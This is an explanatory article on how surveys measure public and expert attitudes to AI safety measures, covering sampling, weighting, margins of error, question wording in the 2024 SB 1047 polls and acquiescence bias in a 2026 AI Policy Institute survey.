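# Measuring public and expert attitudes to AI safety measures: survey design, sample composition and validity

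## How a survey turns opinions about AI safety into numbers

Surveys about AI safety ask people whether they favour safety measures, which are rules or practices meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before its release, outside audits, licences for developers or a ban on certain systems. Polling firms, universities, governments, campaign groups and AI companies all run such surveys. Some cover the general public and others cover people who work on AI. Politicians and campaigners quote the resulting percentages as evidence of what the public, or "the experts", want.

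American pollsters were asking occasional questions about AI by the mid-2010s. In 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a much broader survey of 2,000 US adults through the polling firm YouGov. They asked which AI risks mattered, whom respondents trusted to manage those risks and whether AI needed careful management. Polling grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2024, AI Impacts' running list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), included 45 American surveys that its compilers rated as high-quality. Researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere built a larger collection, the AI SHARE database. According to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), it contains 1,872 items from 218 studies, where an item is a single question or statement with its answer options. The studies date from 2014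 to 2023, so the database covers only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that 71% of Americans think the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Error can enter at every step between a person's opinion and a figure like this. A woman in Wyoming, for example, might vaguely feel that somebody should be checking these systems. For her view to become part of the 71%, she has to belong to the pool of people whom YouGov can invite, and she has to accept the invitation. She then has to understand the question roughly as its writers did and find an answer option that fits her view. Finally, an analyst decides how much weight to give her answer and which answer options to combine.

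### Who could be invited, and who replied

Survey researchers draw possible respondents from a sampling frame, the list or procedure they use to reach a population. People missing from the frame cannot be surveyed, and researchers call the resulting distortion coverage error. Anthropic's frame was YouGov's online panel, so people who never go online could not take part. Anthropic still weighted the answers to match all US residents aged 16 and over.

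YouGov's panel is opt-in, meaning that its members signed up to take online surveys, usually for payment. The alternative is a probability sample, in which nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. This lets statisticians calculate how much the results are likely to vary by chance. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to join an opt-in panel, so pollsters compensate with quotas, as Anthropic did for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each state. Among the 112 AI SHARE studies for which Dreksler and colleagues give a breakdown, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

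Surveys of specialists often use a purposive sample, in which researchers choose respondents for their knowledge or position. Such a sample can be very informative about the people in it, but researchers have no formula for generalizing the results to anyone else.

The choice of population can greatly change a survey's results. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used its exact wording. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording cannot explain this gap of roughly 30 points, but the surveys also differed in date and setting, so the gap cannot all be attributed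 to the difference between voters and students.

Then there are the people who receive an invitation and ignore it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and offered one respondent in ten, by lottery, a $250 gift card. Answers came from 524 of them, or 17%. Of these respondents, 68% said that AI safety deserved a higher priority than it had in 2019. A low response rate does no harm if the silent 83% hold the same mix of views. Nonresponse bias arises when they do not, and its size follows from simple arithmetic:

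$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{replied}} - \bar{y}_{\text{silent}})$$

Here *r* is the response rate and the two averages are the shares who agree in each group. If only half of the researchers who did not respond wanted a higher priority for safety, the bias would be 0.83 × 18, or about 15 percentage points, and the true share among all 3,030 would be 53%. A reader cannot determine from the 524 questionnaires whether this is the case.

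Respondents also drop out after they have started. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports these losses in unusual detail for a Swiss survey of early 2022. People opened the questionnaire 2,318 times but gave up partway in 566 cases. The researchers removed another 238 responses that failed an attention check (a question about favourite colours with a buried instruction to tick both red and green), which left 1,514. Removing careless answers is sensible, but the published percentages then describe only people who finished the questionnaire and passed the check.

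### What the question meant to them

A survey question works only if the respondent and the researcher understand it the same way, and with AI they often do not. Before the polling company Gallup surveyed people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026, its interviewers tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out search tools or the predictive systems that businesses use. An abstract definition of AI, as technology that does what usually takes human thought, confused people more than it helped, so Gallup replaced it with everyday uses and the names of particular products. In a safety survey, a respondent who supports "stronger rules for AI" may be thinking of chatbots that do children's homework,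 while a senator who quotes the result is thinking of models that could help someone build a weapon.

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe ran a split-sample experiment, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a question. They asked whether AI, robots, or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, and the choice of term made no detectable difference. In a separate experiment, they asked which products use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, and the term changed the answers for nine out of ten products. One reading is that people picture different things when they hear these words but agree to "careful management" of nearly all of them. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of their views on any particular technology.

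The answer options also constrain people. Gallup's interviewers asked whether AI made participants feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. One woman in India described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried, an answer that the original question would have reduced to "hopeful". Gallup ended up asking a separate yes/no question about each feeling.

### From answers to a percentage

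After collecting the answers, the pollster usually weights them, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. Suppose that half of the sample are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 80% of the non-graduates support a safety measure, overall support is 70% before weighting and 73% after.

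Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. Anthropic weighted by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Suppose people who are keen to take surveys spend more time online than their neighbours and see AI differently as a result. If this were true within every age and education group, weighting would not remove the resulting error.

Researchers then have to summarize the answers, and they have more freedom in doing so than readers tend to assume. Anthropic had respondents rate their worry about possible harms on a five-point scale and counted everything from "somewhat worried" upwards as worried, so four of the five ratings count towards its finding that 64% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs. Anthropic also included people who answered "don't know" when calculating percentages, which lowers the percentage for every other answer. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82%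 of Americans agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed, 6% disagreed and 12% did not know. Excluding the "don't know" group would raise agreement to 93%.

The choice of headline matters at least as much. Anthropic led its section on governance with the 71% who want government involvement. It also asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight specific areas, and a majority wanted more than a minimal role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Both findings are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate how much regulation people want. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example from 2023, in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A headline saying that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would be accurate but would omit the largest group.

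### The margin of error and what it leaves out

Most published polls carry a margin of error. For a simple random sample, in which every member of the population is equally likely to be drawn and everyone drawn replies, the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share who gave a certain answer and *n* the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's percentage and the population's. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, hence the multiplier. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. It shrinks to 1.9 points if the split is 90 to 10. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

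Each subgroup has its own margin of error, which grows as the subgroup gets smaller. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives ±1.8 points for the full sample of 5,511 and ±8.5 for the 230 Asian adults in it. The simple formula would give ±1.3 and ±6.5. Pew's figures are larger because real samples are not simple random samples and unequal weights reduce precision. This issue comes up again with the American polls of autumn 2026.

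AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, restricts the margin to probability samples and states outright that it does not apply to opt-in online surveys. Anthropic nevertheless attached a "margin of sampling error" of ±0.6 points to its 51,993 panel members (and ±9.1 to those in Wyoming). The size of the sample is little comfort. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, goes through a result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in which the error of a sample depends on the correlation between holding an opinion and ending up in the sample. In a probability sample that correlation is close to zero by design. In an opt-in sample it need not be, and its effect grows with the size of the population:

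$$\text{error} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If *N* is roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, *n* is 51,993 and *p* is 0.71, a correlation ρ of 0.001, which is far too small to notice, produces an error of about 3 points, five times the stated margin. Good weights would remove some of this error, but nobody can say how much.

Even for the best samples, the margin of error covers only random sampling error. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, complains that it encourages readers to forget about people missing from the frame, people who did not reply and questions that measured the wrong thing. Election polls show how much these other errors matter, because they can be checked against the vote count. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American polls with certified results and finds that about 23% missed by more than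 their theoretical margin, when only 5% should have. Kennedy cites a proposal, based on more than 4,000 state-level polls, to double the reported margin. Surveys about AI safety cannot be checked this way, because no national vote shows what everyone thinks of measures such as pre-release testing. A question about licensing AI developers is also surely harder to answer than one about which candidate to vote for.

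### Reliability and validity

An item is reliable if the same people give the same answer when asked again and nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. An item can be reliable without being valid. People might agree year after year that AI "should be carefully managed", but the steady figure might reflect the vagueness of the phrase, or acquiescence bias (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says), more than any wish for a law. Validity does require reliability, because an item cannot be a good measure of a settled opinion if respondents make up an answer on the spot and would make up a different one next week.

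Dreksler and colleagues note that most measures of general attitudes to AI have had little testing for either property. They also find that 88% of the questions in the public-opinion studies in AI SHARE concern what people know or believe about AI, and only 7% concern what they do. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed public surveys on AI in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) and found Western values and assumptions built into the questions, along with patchy reporting of methods. The patchy reporting is the more immediate problem for readers, who cannot judge a question without seeing its wording.

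### Who counts as an expert

The general public is a clearly defined population, and a census describes it. No register of AI experts exists, so researchers have no population figures to weight their samples to, and each team chooses its own definition of an expert.

Zhang and colleagues defined experts as people with papers at two conferences, which gives a clear sampling frame but leaves out most people who write AI policy or build products. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) used a wider category. Of the 170 respondents who named a discipline or chose "none", 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers and 14 came from psychology or cognitive science. Respondents rated their own expertise on the survey's questions at an average of 5.85 on a scale from 0 to 9. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) accepted anyone with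 graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, so its 111 "AI experts" include students as well as safety researchers and engineers.

Company employees are another distinct group. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Those employees see unreleased work, but they also chose to join a company whose strategy assumes rapid progress. A headline about "91% of AI experts" would hide this self-selection.

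An expert on one AI risk is closer to an informed member of the public when judging the others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew professionally. All of them then picked their three greatest worries from the full list of 24, and the order changed. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked twentieth for severity but eighth as a worry.

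Some researchers pick technology workers out of a general sample by asking about degrees and jobs, and the definition they use affects the result. In Zhang and Dafoe's data, people with programming experience were more favourable to developing AI than otherwise similar people, by about a third of a standard deviation. A degree in computer science or engineering made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for that experience.

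## Question wording: the polls on California's SB 1047 in 2024

Between May and September 2024, pollsters ran at least seven surveys about California's SB 1047, and support ranged from 28% to 78%. The bill would have required companies developing the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

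### The polls side by side

Several of the polls came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support in July, and its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* found 65% in early August. Four days after that poll closed, the firm Bold Decision began another, which found only 28% support, according to Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The memo names no sponsor, but the magazine *The American Prospect* reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results just before the legislature's final votes.

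Two more polls followed in September. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, hired YouGov to survey voters across the country, and its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% in support. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote questions for the other poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in support.

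| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Behind it | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | AIPI | 59% | 20% | 22% "not sure" |
| AIPI, August | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | AIPI | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Promoted by the Chamber | 28% | 46% | 26% "neutral" |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Co-sponsor of the bill | 78% | 12% | 10% "not sure" |
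| Joint poll (AIPI) | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | AIPI, with Ball | 62% | 25% | 13% |

All five polls ran online. Few voters can have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so most respondents probably learned about the bill mainly from the question itself.

### What Bold Decision told its respondents

Bold Decision made three statements about the bill before asking for an opinion. The first was that it would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This was partly right, since the bill at the time provided for a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee compliance. But the phrase suggests control over AI models in general, and the bill covered only those that cost more than $100 million to train. The new division was also the least popular of the eight parts of the bill that AIPI had asked about individually in July, with 53% in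 support, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

Respondents then read that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". This is the most misleading part of the wording. As The American Prospect pointed out, the $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any model then known. The state attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and only if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

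In the third statement, respondents read that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. This was an argument against the bill, and they read none in its favor. They also weren't told that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided the bill just by moving its head office to Texas.

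What Bold Decision's question omits matters as much as what it includes, because a respondent who had only its text could not have worked out what the rules were for. The words "safety", "testing" and "harm" do not appear in it. Even Newsom (2024), who rejected the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, summarized it as requiring safeguards "to prevent catastrophic harm".

The previous question added to the effect. In it, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. In the next question, it told them that SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away, and asked for their view "given everything you just read".

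### What the joint poll told its respondents

Colson and Ball covered more of the bill. Respondents first read its official name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which itself presents the bill slightly favorably. They then read that developers of large models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance, that a new state board would regulate the models, and that the attorney general could bring civil actions over violations. Bold Decision had based its whole question on the regulator and the penalties, whereas Colson and Ball described them in drier language and alongside the duties they would enforce.

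The opponents' argument, which came next, was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that many critics held this view, and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill's cost thresholds and later amendments protected open models. The supporters' argument followed: future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and California must make sure that developers take precautions.

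The question presented arguments from both sides, but the one about biological weapons is easier to understand because the danger needs no explanation. To see why a safety law might concentrate power, a respondent has to reason that legal liability could lead to fewer open models, which could in turn weaken competition. If everyone read the arguments in the published order, the one about weapons also came last, just before the request for an opinion.

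The joint question also has gaps. It omits the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured some respondents, and the possible loss of jobs and companies, which would probably have worried others. AIPI had raised the second point in July, telling respondents that opponents feared "red tape" and companies leaving the state, and support was still 59%. However, AIPI also gave those respondents the case for the bill and told them that developers would be liable only if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had failed to take appropriate precautions, which is hard to oppose. It also presented the opponents' case poorly by telling respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", a phrase absent from the question that Ball helped write.

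### One poll, three levels of support

Respondents to the joint poll answered three questions about the bill, and the share siding with its supporters fell from each question to the next. On the first, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Respondents then considered a fuller set of arguments, including the objections that AI laws should focus on present harms and that long-term risks are a matter for the federal government. After that, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Finally, respondents saw who was on each side. The supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. On this last question, 48% sided with the supporters, 33% sided with the critics, and 19% were unsure.

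| | Supports the bill | Agrees with supporters' arguments | Sides with named supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| Democrats | 68% | 61% | 50% |
| Republicans | 53% | 46% | 47% |

The lead fell from 37 points to 15. Between the second and third questions, support fell by 11 points among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans. This would be expected if some Democrats followed Pelosi and Breed, who are both Democrats, or were put off by Musk. But the same people answered all three questions, so the decline could also reflect the increasing number of counterarguments they had been given. The questions also differ in substance, since a person can support a bill and still find its critics' arguments better or dislike its supporters.

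Results on who should regulate AI also varied with the question. Bold Decision asked at which level AI policy is best addressed, and 51% chose the federal level while 25% chose the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. In AIPI's July poll, 57% wanted California to lead on regulation, and 16% wanted it to avoid harsh rules. One person could consistently give the most common answer in all three polls, since someone who would prefer a federal law may well accept a state law in its absence.

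### How much of the gap is wording?

AIPI's August poll and Bold Decision's poll differ by 37 points on support. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the polls also differed in their dates, panels, answer options and preceding questions.

Some of these differences can't have mattered much. The two polls were only four days apart, and Wiener did not amend the bill until 15 August, so both were about the same version. The joint poll was about the amended version, which had dropped the Frontier Model Division. Bold Decision offered "neutral" where AIPI had offered "not sure" in July, and a neutral option may attract people who would otherwise lean one way. But even if all 26% who chose "neutral" had supported the bill instead, support would have reached only 54%.

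AIPI described the bill in identical words in July and in late August, yet support rose from 59% to 70%. Support for individual provisions also rose by similar amounts between AIPI's July and early August polls: from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 83% for cybersecurity protections and from 70% to 80% for liability. Voters are unlikely to have become this much more favorable to every provision in four weeks. A change in the panel, the weighting or the answer options seems a better explanation. If so, polls by the same organization can differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to how they describe the bill.

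In May, David Binder Research polled likely California voters for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor of the bill. It described the bill in almost the same words that YouGov later used in a nationwide poll of voters. Both descriptions spelled out the catastrophes that the bill was meant to prevent and called the required safeguards "reasonable", and neither included an opposing argument. Support was 77% in the first poll and 78% in the second, even though the pollster, population and season were different.

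Even if unexplained drift accounted for ten points of the 37-point gap, 27 points would remain. Bold Decision's question and the one before it are the most likely cause of the rest, but nobody can say how much of it they explain.

### Experiments that isolate wording

Split-sample experiments can measure that share because they assign respondents to different wordings at random. YouGov ran one in Britain on whether the country should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that most people rarely think about. One group read that the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", and 38% agreed. A second group read that it should stay so that everyone can enjoy strict legal protection of their rights, and 21% disagreed. A third group was simply asked to choose between withdrawing and staying, and 20% chose to withdraw. The clause about border control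 therefore nearly doubled support for leaving, although the agree/disagree format of the first two versions may account for a few points of the difference.

By contrast, an American experiment on AI found similar support under three different wordings. In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adults to one of three questions. The first asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 57% were in favour. The second mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks", and support was 61%. The third also included the critics' reply that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened useful research, and support was 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, a difference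 of less than roughly seven points could easily be due to chance, so the test rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

An earlier YouGov poll that month had also used the letter version, which drew 69%. The eight-point difference between the two uses of the same text is twice the largest difference between the three texts. The earlier poll came sooner after the letter and asked different questions beforehand.

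*Putting Things in Context* (Chung, Trollip and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment by the polling firm HarrisX. It asked 12,053 American adults about four little-known topics, giving them either no background or neutral, positive or negative background. On average, neutral background raised support by 13 points, positive background by 11, and even negative background by 6. When respondents read that regulating blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) might reduce innovation and growth, 37% supported more regulation, compared with 28% of those who read no background. Opposition barely changed, and most of the new supporters seem to have come from the "don't know" group, which shrank from 50% to 41%.

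On that evidence, a warning about lost innovation would not have been enough to turn respondents against SB 1047. Bold Decision's question changed the proposal as well as the arguments. In the pause experiment, all three groups judged the same simple measure and differed only in what they were told about who supported or opposed it and why. Chung and colleagues also kept the policy constant. Bold Decision's respondents were judging fines on small startups, while those in the joint poll were judging audits of large developers, so their answers could be expected to differ.

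The British result shows that a one-sided reason can also change opinion when the measure stays the same. People already had views on immigration, and the clause let them apply those views to an obscure treaty. Obscurity alone doesn't predict the size of the effect, since few Americans can have had settled opinions on an AI pause in April 2023 either. Perhaps many had already heard about the letter, so the longer versions told them little new.

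### From results to headlines

Each side also chose which results to publicize. Bold Decision's memo says that likely voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions printed in it asked how concerned they were. Respondents had read the claim about jobs in the survey, and the memo presented it as their opinion.

The 80% figure in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) comes from a question that asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. When AIPI asked Californians the same thing in July with that option, 52% said sign, 14% said veto and 34% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure, 79% of AIPI's respondents said sign. The two polls differ in many ways, but omitting the "not sure" option may have concealed that about a third of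 the public was undecided.

AIPI emphasized support among people who work in the technology industry. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64% of them supported the bill in July and 17% opposed it. Among everyone else, 58% supported it and 20% opposed it, according to the breakdown in AIPI (2024). AIPI does not say how many tech workers it surveyed. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the margin of error would be about nine points before accounting for weighting, which is larger than the six-point difference in support.

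The tech workers' other answers suggest that the group was indeed small. Of these workers, 64% said Newsom should sign the bill, but only 46% wanted their state representatives to vote for it. Among all respondents, the figures were 52% and 47%. AIPI's press release includes the 64% but leaves out the 46%. It also lists tech workers' support for making developers liable as 60%, but the figure in the breakdown is 73%. "Works in tech" covers a payroll clerk at a software company as well as an engineer who trains models, so the result doesn't show what AI experts thought.

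### Can opponents write a fair question together?

The bill's supporters criticised Bold Decision's poll. Wiener told The American Prospect that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor, called it "questionable at best and devious at worst". The Chamber replied that the question drew on the bill's language about financial penalties. That is a weak defence, because the bill also set a threshold that excluded small startups.

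Critics had also objected to the supporters' polls, and AIPI says their criticism was the reason for the joint poll. They had grounds for suspicion, because AIPI says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act, which gives it a clear interest in finding high support. A Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's question at least attempted balance. That seems right about the arguments in the question but too generous about its description of the bill.

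*SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on supporters' accounts, calls the joint poll an "adversarial collaboration", a term for a study designed jointly by people who disagree. The advantage of this method is that neither side can include a claim the other knows to be false. Colson would not have accepted the phrase "small startup companies", and "fear mongering" was dropped when Ball collaborated on the wording.

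But joint drafting accounts only for the objections that the drafters raise. Ball's question included the worry about open-source AI but left out the Chamber's main worry, about companies and jobs. A lobbyist from the Chamber would have written a different joint question and possibly obtained a different majority. Two informed drafters may also agree on a sentence that most voters cannot follow. Agreement on the questions also does not settle how to report the answers. AIPI's title says that 2.5 times as many voters support the bill as oppose it, but the third version of the question would have given a ratio of about 1.5.

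Colson and Ball's most useful decision was probably to ask about the bill in three ways and publish all the results, since a range of 48% to 62% is more informative than either number alone. They could also have given Bold Decision's question to one random group, AIPI's July question to another and their own to a third. With 1,000 people in each group, any difference above about four and a half points would be hard to attribute to chance, so the results could have settled the two sides' argument about how much the wording mattered.

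## Answer format: the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026

Two years after the polls on SB 1047, AIPI ran a national survey, partly to find out whether voters still support AI rules when the question changes. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels 25 questions about AI, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. In its report on the results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI concludes that support for oversight "persists across question framings".

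The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls itself an independent research organization on its website and says it polls because AI policy "must reflect the will of the people". Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate nonprofit that lobbies on AI. For this survey, AIPI stated the narrower aim of recording where voters stand on the main choices in AI regulation once they see the tradeoffs. It published the wording of every question and asked the same people questions in three answer formats, so outsiders can check much of what it concluded.

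### Three formats and three sets of results

In three of the questions, respondents were given a statement to agree or disagree with. Of the respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. On the third statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

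In the support/oppose format, respondents read a proposal, a sentence or two from its supporters and a sentence from its opponents, and then gave their view. AIPI counts three of these items as questions about federal oversight. Support was 59% for government experts testing models for national-security risks, 65% for a formal safety review before release and 71% for a bill requiring companies to run safety tests.

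The remaining format was the forced choice, which asks respondents to pick between two or more stated positions. Five of these items compared federal oversight with a less strict alternative. Oversight received 62% when the alternative was company-led standards and 78% when it was no regulation.

| Format | Items on oversight or control | Share favoring the safety measure | "Not sure" | Opposing argument shown |
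|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree | 3 | 82–86% | 9–10% | None |
| Support/oppose | 3 | 59–71% | 15–18% | In all three |
| Forced choice | 5 | 62–78% | 12–14% | In three of the five |

AIPI changed the subject of the question along with its format, so these figures, from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), don't measure what the agree/disagree format adds. The off-switch question included no cost, responsible agency or mechanism. According to AIPI's report, the phrase could mean licensing computer chips, revoking access to a deployed model or cutting the power to a data center. The item on government testing covers a specific program and includes a warning that it could give the government too much influence over private companies. A respondent could easily favor the off switch and oppose the testing program, whatever the format.

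The two most similar questions in different formats both asked about formal review before release, which had 65% support as a single proposal and 68% in a forced choice against "light-touch oversight". The forced choice also compared the review to the one for new drugs, which may have raised support. None of the agree/disagree statements is as similar to a question in another format.

Fewer people were "not sure" about the statements than about anything else in the table, which suggests a little more strongly that some people with no opinion simply agreed. But the statements were also shorter and easier, which could produce the same pattern.

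### How agreement can come from the format

This readiness to agree, or acquiescence bias, has several possible causes. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarizes a two-step account by the psychologists Knowles and Condon, in which a reader first accepts a sentence provisionally in order to understand it. She may then consider whether she believes it, but this takes effort. If she is tired or bored, or has never thought about the subject, she may skip the second step and answer that she agrees. Other researchers attribute the bias to personality, or to deference toward whoever is running the survey.

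Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* adds that less educated and less informed people agree more readily, and that the effect is stronger when an interviewer is present. AIPI's survey had no interviewers, which should have weakened the effect, but few respondents had probably thought much about off switches for AI before taking it, which may have made them readier to agree.

AIPI's three statements cannot reveal how much of this went on, because agreeing with any of them meant favoring safety. Suppose that a share *s* of people really hold the view in a statement and that acquiescence adds *b* points to agreement. If a second group sees the reverse of the statement, acquiescence works against the view and takes *b* points away:

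$$\text{agree with the statement} = s + b \qquad\quad \text{disagree with its reverse} = s - b$$

The off-switch result alone gives *s* + *b* = 86, which fits a true share (*s*) of 86% with no bias (*b*) or a true share of 70% with a bias of 16 points. Asking about Congress or smarter-than-human systems doesn't help separate the two, because each statement adds another unknown *s*. Three high percentages may reflect the same bias rather than confirm one another.

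To separate the true share from the bias, AIPI could have shown half its sample a reversed statement, at almost no cost: "The most powerful AI systems do not need a guaranteed off switch". If, say, 70% had disagreed with it, the true share would be 78% and the bias 8 points. With about 500 people per version, and allowing for AIPI's weighting, a gap of more than about six points between the two versions would be hard to attribute to chance.

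### How large the effect is elsewhere

Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), ran this test on 53 questions about political facts, rumors and conspiracy theories, in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, respondents saw either the original statement or its negation, chosen at random. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he did not. Hill and Roberts then compared the share of each group that endorsed the original claim, counting "don't know" as not endorsing it.

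Without acquiescence, the two shares should match, apart from chance. The original wording produced the higher share in 52 of the 53 comparisons. Some questions showed almost no gap, but the share endorsing a claim about the FBI director and Hillary Clinton's emails was 64% with the original wording and 22% with the negated wording. Not every negation was a perfect logical opposite, so Hill and Roberts separately examined the 35 questions where it was. The average bias on those questions was slightly larger, at 8.9 points compared with 7.3 for the others.

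Most of these questions concerned facts, and Hill and Roberts say that the effect on policy views still needs study. But one of their items is close to AIPI's because it concerns what people ought to do. Eighty percent agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the version with "need not" in place of "should". The formula above gives a corrected share of 66% and a bias of 14 points.

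A bias of 14 points would reduce AIPI's three results to between 68% and 72%. Even the 21 points implied by the FBI question would leave the lowest at 61%. These bias estimates come from other topics and other samples, and the formula assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both directions, which Hill and Roberts acknowledge they did not test. They also excluded respondents who failed attention checks, whereas AIPI kept such respondents and gave them less weight, so AIPI's answers may contain more careless agreement. Still, only an unusually large bias would turn any of the three majorities into a minority.

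The breakdown by group in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that acquiescence explains most of the agreement. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among younger and less educated people. In AIPI's survey, 74% of voters under 35 agreed with the off switch, compared with 94% of those aged 65 and over, and graduates (87%) agreed about as often as non-graduates (85%). Real differences of opinion could be hiding the bias, for example if young voters support the off switch much less than the 74% suggests.

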